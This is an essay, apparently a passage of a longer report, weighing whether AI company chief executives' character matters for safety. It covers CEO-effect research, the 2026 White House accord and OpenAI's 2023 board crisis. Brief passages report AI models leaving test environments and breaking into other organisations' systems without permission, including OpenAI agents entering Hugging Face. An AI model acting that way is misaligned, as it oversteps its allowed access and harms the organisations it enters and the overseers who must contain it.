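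### Executives who move, fall ill or die

Boards don't choose chief executives at random, which weakens all these estimates in a way that better statistics can't fix. A board may appoint a bold leader because the company is about to expand anyway. Researchers have therefore looked for cases where the leader changed, or was absent, for reasons unrelated to the business.

Marianne Bertrand and Antoinette Schoar (2003) followed executives from one company to another. If a manager borrows heavily at one company and then at the next, the manager is probably the reason. Bertrand and Schoar found that managers had large effects on both performance and policies. But *Good and Bad CEOs* (Jenter, Matveyev and Roth, 2024) reports that Fee, Hadlock and Pierce (2013) could not reproduce the result in a larger sample. Executives who move are also unusual. Quigley and Hambrick cite an earlier finding that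 only about 5–7% of chief executives had led more than one company, and that the companies that hired these executives wanted someone who would make a difference.

A chief executive's illness is closer to a natural experiment. *Do CEOs Matter?* (Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon, 2020) matched hospital records to the accounts of 12,753 Danish companies from 1996 to 2012. A ten-day hospital stay by the chief executive lowered operating profitability by half a percentage point, or 5.8% of its average level. Investment and growth also fell, and financial distress became more likely. When other senior managers went into hospital, the effect was about half as large. Bolinger, Brookman and Thistle decomposed variance for 2,687 chief executives and 11,501 other top managers, and also found that the other managers mattered, but less than chief executives.

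To test whether poor results had made the executives ill, Bennedsen and colleagues looked separately at illnesses that medical research does not link to stress, and found similar effects. They also checked the deadliest diseases, for which nobody would put off treatment until work was quieter.

The hospital study shows that companies do worse when their chief executive is away from work, but not that one chief executive differs much from another. An absence would still hurt a company if all chief executives were equally good. For AI safety, the more important question is usually whether somebody else in the same job would have acted differently.

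Sudden deaths provide better evidence on this, because a successor takes over. Jenter and colleagues studied 152 sudden deaths of chief executives at listed American companies between 1980 and 2012. Share prices fell by an average of about 1% over four days, which was not statistically significant. But the price fell by at least 13% in a tenth of cases and rose by at least 11% in another tenth. Investors evidently thought that some companies had lost an exceptional leader and that others were better off without theirs.

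The differences were greatest for founders. Share prices fell by 5.9% on average when a founder under 59 (the youngest third of chief executives) died, and rose by 7.0% when a founder over 65 (the oldest third) died. Jenter and colleagues suggest that founders have more control or are harder to remove, which would magnify the effects of both good and bad leadership.

Share prices reflect what investors believe, and investors may romanticise leaders. Quigley and colleagues found that share price reactions to 240 unexpected deaths of chief executives grew between 1950 and 2009, which could mean either that chief executives had become more influential or that shareholders increasingly thought so. Jenter and colleagues therefore checked how companies fared afterwards, and investors seem to have had a fair idea of which leaders were helping. Over three years, companies in the third with the worst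 share price reactions were 8.5 percentage points more likely than comparable companies to go bankrupt, leave the stock exchange or close, while those in the third with the best reactions were 5.7 points less likely.

This also explains why Fee and colleagues found no change in average performance after chief executives died. Gains at some companies offset losses at others, so the average change can be near zero even if leaders matter a great deal.

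### From profit to safety

Profit is a poor stand-in for safety in measuring a chief executive's influence, because it depends on customers, competitors and the economy. A chief executive might have more influence over safety practices, since a company largely decides for itself how much testing to do.

The closest evidence concerns corporate social responsibility, meaning voluntary policies that benefit people other than shareholders. Wernicke and colleagues estimated that chief executives account for about 30% of the variance in American companies' social responsibility ratings. The effect varied little across the six areas they examined, which included products, employees and the environment. It also remained when they looked only at changes of leader unrelated to the company's performance.

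This 30% for social responsibility is lower than the comparable figure for profit. Wernicke and colleagues used Hambrick and Quigley's technique, which gave 38.5% for return on assets. The usual 15% for profit comes from other methods, so comparing it with the 30% doesn't show that leaders matter twice as much for responsible conduct. The criticism by Rönkkö and colleagues also applies to the 30% figure.

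Wernicke and colleagues argue that luck is less of a problem here because a company chooses its social policies deliberately. They are partly right, since a faulty product launch can ruin a year's profits but can't by itself make a company adopt a human rights policy. But rating agencies make mistakes, and mistakes that persist through a leader's tenure can look like the leader's influence.

The CEO effect was smaller for irresponsible activities than for responsible ones. This matters for AI because a safety failure is more like an irresponsible activity. A chief executive may be able to start a charitable programme or a safety team just by approving it, but preventing harm requires many people to do their jobs properly, which includes listening to the safety team.

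None of these studies counted injuries, accidents or product recalls, which would also be hard to attribute to the right chief executive. The recall at General Motors cost the company money under Barra, although the decisions behind it came before her tenure. If a frontier AI company cuts its testing this year and the harm appears in three years, it may count against the next chief executive.

### How much freedom AI executives have

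Leaders also differ in how much they can decide. In the 1980s, some scholars thought that executives shaped their companies, and others that markets and institutions left them little choice. In 1987, the management researchers Donald Hambrick and Sydney Finkelstein used the idea of managerial discretion to propose that both could be right about different companies. A leader's discretion depends on the outside environment and the organisation. It also depends on the leader, because some people notice options that others miss or are willing to try what others would not.

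Replacing a leader who has little discretion should have little effect, because the successor will face the same constraints. The choice of leader matters more when the position carries a lot of discretion, because whoever holds it can do much more good or harm.

Most of the evidence fits. The CEO effect is far larger in the United States than in Japan, which researchers attribute to cultural differences in how much room individuals have to act. In Denmark, Bennedsen and colleagues found larger effects in fast-growing industries, industries with highly educated staff, family companies and companies without a board. Conditions can also change quickly. Kleindienst, Haj Youssef and colleagues found in *Does the CEO effect differ in times of crisis?* that during the global financial crisis, the CEO effect in American companies fell for accounting profits and rose for market value.

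Frontier AI companies meet several of the conditions for high discretion. They are growing fast and employ highly educated people. Founders have voting control at Meta, SpaceX and, on general shareholder matters, Anthropic. AI is regulated more lightly than medicines or aircraft, so companies still make most decisions about what to release. At OpenAI, Altman normally makes the final decision.

Other conditions limit a chief executive's freedom. Training a frontier model takes enormous funding and computing power, and a leader who depends on investors and chip suppliers has to keep them satisfied. Meta and Google can pay for much of this with advertising profits, so their leaders are freer in this respect than Altman or Amodei. Skilled researchers are scarce and can leave for a rival. Competitors may also release a similar model within weeks, which makes any long delay expensive.

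These constraints limit some decisions much more than others. A chief executive who wanted to stop developing more capable models for a year would probably lose staff, customers and investors, and might lose the job too. Rivals would carry on, so the overall danger might hardly change. But few investors or competitors could stop the same chief executive from spending more on testing, holding back one model for a month, listening to the safety staff or telling regulators the truth about a failed test.

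So AI company leaders probably have a lot of discretion over how carefully their own company behaves and much less over how fast the industry moves. In the hospital case, it would make sense to ask why the chief executive overruled the safety staff, but his character would be a poor explanation of why several companies were racing to release such a model.

Of the five leaders, Musk has the most discretion, because he has voting control and his company can draw on its other businesses. Hassabis has the least. Altman and Amodei fall in between, and how much discretion they have depends partly on whether the bodies that oversee them are willing to use their powers.

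### Disasters that don't appear in the averages

Researchers could not simply repeat these studies on frontier AI companies. Five companies are too few for a variance decomposition, and Meta and Anthropic would not qualify because each has had only one chief executive. Fitza, like Quigley and Graffin, had to exclude companies with only one chief executive during the study period, because there is no way to separate that leader's effect from the company's.

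Variance decomposition also misses anything that all leaders do alike. If competition pushed every AI executive to accept the same dangerous risk, the measured CEO effect on risk would be zero, even though each of them might have been able to refuse.

The most serious limitation is that these studies are poorly suited to assessing rare catastrophes. Researchers often remove extreme results so that a few strange years don't dominate the analysis. Quigley and Graffin, following Fitza, dropped the most profitable 1% of yearly results and the least profitable 1%. That is sensible for studying ordinary profits, but the extreme cases may matter most for safety. Company accounts also leave out most of the harm a disaster does to other people.

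Even with perfect records of every disaster, the CEO effect would be misleading. Suppose half of all chief executives are careful and run a 0.1% risk of catastrophe each year, while the other half are reckless and run a 1% risk. The average risk is 0.55%. For an event that either happens or doesn't, the total variance is

0.0055 × (1 − 0.0055) ≈ 0.00547.

Each group's risk is 0.0045 away from the average, so the variance between the groups is

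0.0045² ≈ 0.00002.

Dividing the second number by the first gives a CEO effect of about 0.4%. Almost all the variance comes from chance, because even reckless leaders get through most years without a catastrophe. Yet replacing a reckless chief executive with a careful one would cut the risk by 90%, and the risk over ten years would fall from nearly 10% to about 1%.

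## A leader's character and promises as a safeguard

If AI executives have a lot of discretion over how carefully their own companies behave, it seems sensible to want careful people in those jobs. The argument for judging their character has four steps:

1. Outside rules leave AI company leaders a wide choice about safety.
2. A leader's character predicts how he will use that choice.
3. Outsiders can learn enough about his character to act on it.
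4. So outsiders, such as investors, regulators and prospective staff, should judge leaders' characters and act on what they find.

### How much the rules leave open

In the United States, the first premise is mostly true. An executive order of June 2026 invited companies to give national security agencies early access to their most capable hacking models, but it gave the government no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). In August, officials met the main developers to clear up confusion about the rules for frontier models. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that smaller AI companies were unhappy about being left uninformed. At the end of September, President Trump still opposed federal legislation and Congress was deadlocked, according to Duball's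 *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

A company that is free of licensing rules can still be sued. A class action accuses OpenAI of violating a California computer-access statute after its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". But lawsuits come after the harm, and when nobody knows how a court will rule, the chief executive has to decide how seriously to take the risk. A cautious one might delay a release, while another might go ahead and accept the legal expense.

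Freese (2026), in *Safety Cannot Depend on CEO Character*, accepts that leaders have this much freedom and thinks this should be fixed. She points out that nobody bases food safety on a chief executive's personal feelings about salmonella, and writes, "Good governance begins where we stop needing good people to be in charge." She is right about the goal, but food companies already have inspectors and frontier AI companies mostly don't, so for now one person at each company makes these decisions alone. That person can also lobby for or against rules that would reduce this freedom, so their character may affect how soon those rules are adopted.

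### Whether character predicts conduct

Few chief executives will take a personality test for a researcher, so Chatterjee and Hambrick (2007), in *It's all about me*, estimated the narcissism of 111 computer-industry chief executives from indirect signs between 1992 and 2004. They looked at how prominent each executive's photograph was in the annual report, how prominently he featured in press releases, how often he said "I" and "me" in interviews, and how much more he earned than the next-best-paid executive.

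Companies with more narcissistic leaders changed strategy more often and made more and larger acquisitions. Their results varied more, but on average were no better or worse than those of other companies.

Wider swings matter more for safety than for profit. Two companies' yearly outcomes could follow bell curves with the same average, but with one curve 50% wider. If a disaster is any outcome at least three of the narrower curve's standard deviations below average, the company with the narrower curve has a 0.13% chance of one each year. The other has a 2.3% chance, about 17 times as high. Nobody has shown that narcissism widens safety outcomes in this way, and the study measured strategy and financial performance rather than accidents.

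The measures are also indirect. A large photograph may reflect the publicity department's taste, and a founder may earn far more than his deputies for reasons unrelated to vanity. Researchers, including Junge et al. (2024) in *Narcissism at the CEO–TMT Interface*, were still working on better measures 17 years later.

A follow-up study, *Executive Personality, Capability Cues, and Risk Taking* (Chatterjee and Hambrick, 2011), examined how chief executives' appetite for risk changed after signs that they were doing well. More narcissistic executives responded less than others to their company's recent results and more to public praise. This fits the theory that celebrity makes chief executives overconfident, and suggests that some are much more susceptible than others.

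The evidence on dishonesty is closer to what people worry about in AI executives. *Executives' "Off-The-Job" Behavior, Corporate Culture, and Financial Reporting Risk* (Davidson, Dey and Smith, 2012 working paper, published in a journal in 2015) compared executives' private conduct with fraud at their companies. It found that chief executives and finance chiefs with a legal record were more likely to commit fraud. Accounting Today's *Executives’ Off-the-Job Behavior Could Indicate Fraud*, which described a 2011 version of the study, reported that the probability of fraud was about 120% higher under a chief executive with a record than under one without.

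That sounds like a strong warning sign, but it would be a poor way to screen leaders. Suppose 200 of 1,000 chief executives have a record, and that fraud occurs at 2% of the companies whose leaders have none. Those 800 companies will produce 16 frauds. At 120% above 2%, the rate for the other 200 is 4.4%, which gives about 9 frauds. A rule that barred everyone with a record would exclude 191 people whose companies had no fraud and still miss 16 of the 25 frauds. (The 200 and the 2% are invented, but any rare offence gives a similar result.)

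*Do Misstated Financial Statements Cause CEOs To Speed?* (2014) points out that the legal infractions included speeding tickets and that the sample of frauds came from enforcement releases by the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator. The sample therefore includes only frauds that the regulator caught. Fraud is also deliberate, whereas a chief executive can release a dangerous model while believing it is safe.

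Davidson and his co-authors also recorded whether executives owned luxury goods, and this part of the study may be more useful. Chief executives with expensive tastes were no more likely to commit fraud themselves, but other people at their companies were, and unintentional reporting errors were also more common. During these leaders' tenures, boards tended to monitor less closely and executives' pay tended to give them more reason to misreport. This could mean that a leader's character affects safety by slowly changing the company's controls, or that lax boards tend to hire chief executives with expensive tastes.

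People who think incentives explain nearly everything see a leader's character as beside the point, because they believe enough money and power would corrupt anyone. The usual reply is that some people are harder to corrupt than others, and that the most resistant tend to set up rewards and checks early on that keep them honest. It is also hard to see how good incentives would arise if nobody acted against bad ones. Still, running a frontier AI company attracts people with extraordinary ambition and confidence in their own judgement, so the few who reach the top may be worse than average on the traits that matter here.

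The second premise is probably true in a weak form. Character shifts the odds, by an amount that nobody has measured for AI safety.

### What outsiders can find out

Most of what the public knows about AI executives comes from what they choose to say. In September 2026, Amodei published an essay arguing that companies must slow the advance of their most powerful models so that safety work can catch up. Altman also argued for pacing development. Umoh, in *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous*, observes that Amodei's proposed limits depend on coordination across the industry, not on Anthropic acting alone.

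A reader can't tell from the essay whether the leader who wrote it was sincere. A sincere leader would have good reason to attach that condition, because slowing down alone might only hand the lead to a less careful rival, but an insincere one might attach it because he expected nobody would ever meet it.

Actions that require a sacrifice are better evidence than interviews. NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that on 28 September OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, which presumably required some sacrifice. But it did so the day before a White House meeting on AI safety, with the whole industry under scrutiny, so the decision may be a poor guide to what OpenAI does without that scrutiny.

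Employees see much more than outsiders do, so their resignations attract a lot of attention. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and warned that the frontier companies were racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". Umoh describes the choice such employees face using the economist Albert Hirschman's terms, "exit" and "voice". Employees who leave can speak freely but lose their access and influence. She adds that the longer someone has worked on a system they later call dangerous, the harder it is to tell principled dissent from an attempt to clear their own name.

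Coxon's resignation is not clearly a judgment on Amodei, because Coxon's warning was about the frontier companies in general. If someone who has worked under both Altman and Amodei thinks both companies are gambling, the more likely explanation is something the companies share, such as the race between them, though one resignation is weak evidence either way.

In October 2026, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, called on safety-minded staff to leave the frontier AI companies. Researchers who follow this advice no longer rely on their leader's good intentions, even if they know him well.

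Resignations by safety researchers could make the companies safer, because skilled researchers are scarce and losing them is one of the few penalties a chief executive can't ignore. However, if the most worried people leave, the chief executive will get advice from the less worried ones, and the public will have fewer witnesses inside the company. Their departure does little harm if they had no power, as in the hospital case, but it removes a safeguard if they could have stopped a release.

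Even when information about a leader is reliable, the right response depends on who has it. A board can hire someone else and a researcher can choose another employer, but a regulator usually can't pick a company's chief executive. Good evidence that a leader has lied to officials is a reason to inspect the company sooner and trust its reports less. A reputation for honesty isn't much of a reason to skip the inspection, because honest people make mistakes and a successor may be less honest.

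### Swapping the leader, then the board

A thought experiment about the company in the hospital case can help separate the leader's influence from that of the arrangements around him. In one version, the company keeps its chief executive but has a different board and different owners, who are able and willing to stop the release. In the other, it keeps its original board and owners but has a more careful chief executive. Which change would have prevented the release?

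The answer depends on the starting point. The probabilities in this table are invented, but the pattern is plausible.

| Chance of the risky release | Board and owners can't or won't stop it | Board and owners can and will stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Reckless chief executive | 90% | 20% |
| Careful chief executive | 30% | 10% |

Replacing the reckless leader with the careful one cuts the chance of release by 60 percentage points under the weak board, but by only 10 under the strong board. Strengthening the board cuts the chance by 70 points if the leader is reckless and 20 if he is careful. People who disagree about whether character or structure matters more may be thinking of different companies.

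Musk's character matters a great deal at SpaceX because he has voting control, so replacing him would also require a change in ownership. Replacing Hassabis would probably matter less, since his superiors would remain. Character tends to matter most at companies where nobody can replace the leader, which is also where outsiders can do the least with what they learn about it.

Another version of the case keeps the same leader, board and owners but changes the competition. If a rival was going to release an equally dangerous model the same week, the criminals might have attacked the hospital with that one. In that case, no change inside the first company would have helped much.

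A leader's character and the strength of the board's oversight aren't independent. Boards choose chief executives, but a chief executive who stays long enough often influences who joins the board. A careful leader might use that influence to appoint directors who would stand up to him, while a reckless one might appoint his friends. This is probably the best argument for caring about character early in a company's life, when it is still writing its rules.

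### Trusting a well-regarded leader

Critics of the focus on personality usually have distrusted leaders in mind, but the same questions apply to leaders people admire. Anthropic's Amodei is the obvious example, because many people who worry about AI regard him as the most safety-minded of the five leaders.

Even if Dario Amodei's reputation for caution is deserved, someone who trusts Anthropic because of it should imagine the company under a less careful chief executive, with the same investors, founders' votes and Long-Term Benefit Trust. If it would still behave well, they are trusting its governance. If it would become much more dangerous, they are trusting one man, and the protection ends when he leaves or changes his mind.

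Anthropic's good intentions haven't prevented failures like those at other companies. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that by the end of September 2026, Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and got into other organisations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed incidents in which models went beyond their test environments. The three companies' chief executives have very different reputations, so the similar failures suggest a common cause. Perhaps all three companies were testing powerful agents faster than they could secure the tests.

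The comparison is rough because it includes only incidents that companies disclosed, so a more honest company might look worse by reporting more. Amodei's defenders could fairly count the four reports in his favour. But a leader's honesty helps more with reporting failures than with preventing them.

Trust can also make people careless. An investor or official who is sure of a leader's motives may not ask for the test results, and then nobody outside the company can notice an honest mistake.

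### The White House accord

A promise gives outsiders something they can check, which a leader's character does not. On 29 September 2026 Trump and six technology executives signed a two-page agreement called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Duball refers to as the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". ("Super intelligence" is the term that Trump has told federal agencies to use for AI.)

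Amodei signed for Anthropic, Zuckerberg for Meta, Musk for xAI, Sundar Pichai for Google and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed for the company. Altman gave a television interview about safety that day but did not sign. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but didn't sign either.

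Trump called the accord "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution", according to NPR and The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). If the moral obligation falls on the people who signed, it does not bind Altman or Hassabis. If it falls on the companies, it hardly matters who signed. The White House has since treated the accord as an agreement with the companies.

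Despite the ceremony, the accord contains nothing about character. Mascellino describes four layers of control:

- Each company should monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including risks from hacking and from biological and chemical weapons.
- An internal team should check that this monitoring works and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator should assess the controls.
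- An independent committee of the board should receive reports from all of these people and make sure that the company acts on them.

A group of famous men made what looked like a personal promise to build structures that would check them. Zuckerberg played a large part. He began thinking about the pact at a state dinner the week before, according to a source quoted in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026). In this case, a leader's personal initiative did produce commitments about structure, though weak ones. At Meta, an "independent" committee would consist of directors whom Zuckerberg can remove with his own votes. The same problem arises with Musk at SpaceX.

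Duball reports that the White House announced no mechanism for enforcing the accord. Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) report in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* that Trump said the companies would be "policing each other". That seems optimistic, because rivals can't see one another's internal controls, and a company with problems of its own has little reason to accuse others. Public opinion may apply some pressure. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm.

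Two academics whom NPR interviewed disliked the arrangement for different reasons. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, was sceptical of self-policing and thought it crucial that the companies' intentions match the public interest. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, wanted legal liability, regulation and an end to the race that drives unsafe decisions. These remedies would work whatever the executives intended. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, was more favourable. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) calls the framework "in many ways a positive step" towards self-regulation but notes that other questions remain unanswered.

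### What the companies have done since

The accord gave no dates. On 15 October the White House's AI task force, which the government calls the Super Intelligence Force, adopted its charter and began a 120-day term that should end in mid-February 2027. It commissioned a report on AI risks from the president's science advisers (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). It also told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "A failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

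On 3 December the task force and the six companies met and agreed on deadlines, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The right-hand column below is an inference from how companies normally work.

| Promise | Deadline | What a new chief executive could do |
|---|---|---|
| Form an internal team to monitor model safety | 31 December 2026 | Reassign the team |
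| Hire an external auditor | 31 December 2026 | Let the contract lapse, or narrow it |
| Announce a plan and timetable for technical controls | 31 December 2026 | Revise the plan, in public |
| Have minimum internal standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 | Rewrite the standards |
| Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance | 31 January 2027 | Little, unless he controls the board |

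These arrangements would remain after the executives who signed them leave, unless a successor removed them. That is an advantage over a leader's good intentions. But apart from the board committee, they mostly depend on the successor's willingness to keep them. The last promise, that the committee will meet, is also the most weakly worded. The White House said only that the companies "will aim to" have it meet, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

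The pledges remain voluntary, with no deadline for completing the audits. The accord also does not define who is qualified to audit a frontier model or what makes an auditor independent, as Desai (2026) complains in *Schellman CEO*. A company could still keep its promise if it hired a firm that had helped design the controls, or asked the firm to check only a few of them. Desai is right about this gap, though she runs a company that sells such audits and so stands to gain from stricter standards.

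Keeping some of these promises would also reveal very little about a company's leader because, as NPR notes, companies were already taking some of these steps or had committed to them before. OpenAI's agreement with California's attorney general already provides for a safety committee that can halt a release. That provision is stronger than anything in the accord and is backed by a public official.

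### How companies kept earlier promises

In July 2023, seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House, including to test models before release, protect them from theft and share information about risks. Nine more companies joined later. All six companies that signed the 2026 accord, except xAI, had made these earlier commitments.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani, 2025) broke each commitment into specific actions and scored all 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. The average score was a little over half, and OpenAI came first with 83%.

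Companies scored worst on securing model weights, the files of numbers that a thief would need to copy a trained model. The average score was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. The researchers could score only public evidence, and companies have reasons to keep their defences quiet, so some may have had good security that they didn't describe. But outsiders who can't check whether a company has kept a promise must rely on its leader's word.

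OpenAI ranked first for compliance, even though its board had dismissed Altman in 2023 for not being consistently candid. His reputation may be unfair, or a large company with many staff and a lot of public attention may be better at publishing documents. Either way, his reputation would not have helped much in predicting the scores.

If the same pattern holds, most of the six companies will probably meet the accord's visible deadlines, because hiring an auditor and forming a team are easy to announce. The harder test will come when an auditor finds a serious fault shortly before a planned release. The accord does not require the company to publish the finding or delay the model, so the public may not learn what the chief executive decided.

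## OpenAI from 2023 to 2026: one man's conduct or the company's structure

OpenAI is the only one of the five companies whose board has dismissed its chief executive. Sam Altman returned within five days, and people still disagree about why. One explanation is that he misled the directors who were supposed to supervise him. Another is that OpenAI's need for money and staff would have forced those directors to back down whoever was chief executive.

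### The dismissal and the return

In autumn 2023, a nonprofit board controlled all of OpenAI. Three of its six members worked there: Altman, Greg Brockman, who chaired the board, and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The other three, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner, were outsiders who owned no shares in the company.

Sutskever did much to start the move against Altman. He later testified that he had spent about a year collecting evidence of a "consistent pattern of lying", according to The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). He had also long discussed removing Altman with Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. At the board's request, he compiled his evidence into a 52-page document. Toner testified that the directors had no single reason for acting but saw "a pattern of behavior" related to Altman's honesty and his resistance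 to oversight, according to Ortutay and O'Brien's *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (2026).

The directors had learned of some important events late. Shivon Zilis, a former director, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about the release of ChatGPT without any communication with the board, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Zilis works for one of Elon Musk's companies and has four children with him, so she is not a neutral witness. After a board meeting, an employee asked McCauley privately whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Microsoft had released an early version of ChatGPT there without completing a required safety review, and Altman had briefed the directors for hours without mentioning it. This account comes from a New Yorker article that Zvi Mowshowitz's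 blog quotes at length (thezvi, *OpenAI #16*).

On Friday 17 November 2023, the other four directors dismissed Altman as chief executive, removed him and Brockman from the board, and made Murati interim chief executive. In OpenAI's (2023) announcement, they wrote that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered the board's work, but they gave no examples.

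Their plan collapsed almost at once. Brockman resigned in protest and Murati tried to rehire Altman, as Fortune (2023) reported. Altman set up what he called a "sort of government-in-exile" at his house in San Francisco and lobbied investors. Microsoft, which invested $13 billion in OpenAI between 2019 and 2023, proposed to take Altman, Brockman and other employees into a new subsidiary. That made the employees' threat to leave credible, because they could move there together. About 700 of them joined in pressing the board. The directors met Anthropic to discuss a merger that would have put Anthropic in charge of OpenAI, but the merger did not happen.

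Sutskever then changed sides. He testified that he signed a letter supporting Altman's return because he wanted to keep the company from being destroyed. Murati testified that Altman had at times deceived her and had undermined her in her job, but she too wanted him to stay because she thought OpenAI "was at catastrophic risk of falling apart".

OpenAI rehired Altman on 21 November. Of the four directors who had dismissed him, Sutskever, Toner and McCauley lost their board seats and D'Angelo kept his.

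### The outside review

Two new directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, oversaw a review of what had happened. They chose the law firm WilmerHale to conduct it, according to OpenAI (2023). Its lawyers interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of the findings but no report, as OODA Loop (2024) noted.

OpenAI released a summary of WilmerHale's review when it announced that Altman would rejoin the board. The summary attributes his dismissal to a breakdown in trust. WilmerHale found that the previous directors had not acted out of concern about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It also found that they had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

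That last finding clears Altman of less than it seems to, because a board may dismiss a chief executive it no longer trusts even if his conduct doesn't force it to. But the summary doesn't confirm the accusation either. WilmerHale concluded that the board's announcement had accurately given the directors' reasons, which doesn't establish that Altman had misled them.

The separation between trust and safety is also doubtful. Directors can't inspect a model, so they depend on what managers tell them about tests and reviews. If a chief executive doesn't tell them that a safety review was missed, they have a problem with safety as well as with trust. Toner and McCauley seem to have shared this view. They said they had told the investigators that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable", according to Techlife News' *OpenAI has full confidence in CEO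 Sam Altman after investigation* (2024).

WilmerHale mainly criticised the old directors for dismissing Altman in a hurry, without warning important stakeholders, holding a full inquiry or giving him a chance to respond. It also said they had failed to foresee that the dismissal would destabilise the company.

The review led to another dispute about candour. Altman told The New Yorker he believed that every director who joined after his return had received an oral briefing on the findings. Somebody with direct knowledge called this "an absolute, outright lie". Some directors told the magazine that doubts about the review might make another one necessary.

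### The change of corporate form

OpenAI's commercial operations became a public benefit corporation in October 2025. Altman later defended the for-profit structure in court as the only way to raise enough money to develop safe and powerful AI, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*.

By 2017 OpenAI's founders were already convinced that they needed a for-profit arm to raise money and attract researchers, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). Musk, one of the founders, wanted to control the company. The others refused, and he left the board in 2018. By the time his lawsuit went to trial, investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion.

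### The New Yorker investigation

Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published their investigation of Altman in The New Yorker in April 2026. They had spoken to more than 100 people close to him and to Altman himself many times. In WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI*, a radio interview, both reporters stress that they found no single piece of decisive evidence. They found a large number of smaller incidents, some of them silly. Colleagues recalled Altman presenting himself as a champion table tennis player and then turning out to be one of the worst players in the office. (Altman said that he had probably been joking.)

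The reporters obtained Sutskever's material, as well as notes that Dario Amodei kept while he was a senior employee at OpenAI. Amodei had written, "The problem with OpenAI is Sam himself."

These are some of the more serious claims in the article, as thezvi quotes or summarises them.

| Claim | Evidence | Answer from Altman or OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured to a team working on the control of superhuman AI, then gave it far less | OpenAI made the promise publicly in 2023. Four people who worked on the team or closely with it put the real figure at 1–2% | OpenAI disputes that it kept the better hardware for profitable work |
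| Altman secretly agreed to resign if Brockman and Sutskever both thought it necessary, in exchange for becoming chief executive | All three men confirm that there was a pact | Altman disputes the exchange and says he took the job only because others asked him to |
| Altman denied that a deal with Microsoft contained a clause letting Microsoft block mergers, until Amodei read it aloud | Amodei's account | Altman does not remember this |
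| OpenAI wrongly recorded a director's vote against its first for-profit structure as an abstention | Notes from the time | OpenAI says several employees recall him abstaining, and supplied minutes that agree |
| Executives considered making rival governments compete to fund OpenAI's technology | Several people involved, and documents from the time | Brockman says he was not serious; OpenAI calls it one of many ideas |
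| When directors pressed Altman about deception after the dismissal, he replied "I can't change my personality" | People on the call | Altman does not recall saying it |

The public promise of computing power and the existence of the pact are well established. The other rows are based on recollections and notes, often from people who had fallen out with Altman. Holden Karnofsky, the director in the disputed vote, is Amodei's brother-in-law.

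The clause about mergers mattered because OpenAI's charter committed it, in some circumstances, to stop competing with another company close to building artificial general intelligence and to help that company instead. Amodei had made preserving that promise his most important safety demand. If Microsoft could veto a merger, the promise was much weaker, whatever Altman said about it.

Farrow and Marantz also investigated rumours about Altman's private life and found no evidence for the worst of them. Farrow said that Altman's rivals had pushed the stories hard, and that some came from Musk's intermediaries, a few of whom Musk had paid. He thought the false stories had distracted from the better-supported criticism. That criticism concerned what Altman told colleagues and directors, which bears directly on whether anyone could supervise him.

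Altman acknowledged to the reporters that he had a tendency to please people and said he had changed over time. Farrow found this fairly sincere and did not think Altman especially Machiavellian. When the reporters asked whether running an AI company required unusual integrity, Altman first answered that many businesses could have a huge impact on society. He later sent a statement saying that the job did require it.

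### The trial of Musk's suit

Musk had sued in 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of breaching a charitable trust by turning a charity into a business after he had given it $38 million, and of unjustly enriching themselves. He accused Microsoft of helping them. He asked the court to make OpenAI and Microsoft pay up to $150 billion to the nonprofit, to undo the for-profit conversion and to remove Altman and Brockman from their posts. OpenAI's lawyers replied that his donations had come without conditions, that he had himself supported a for-profit subsidiary, and that he was trying to damage a competitor of xAI.

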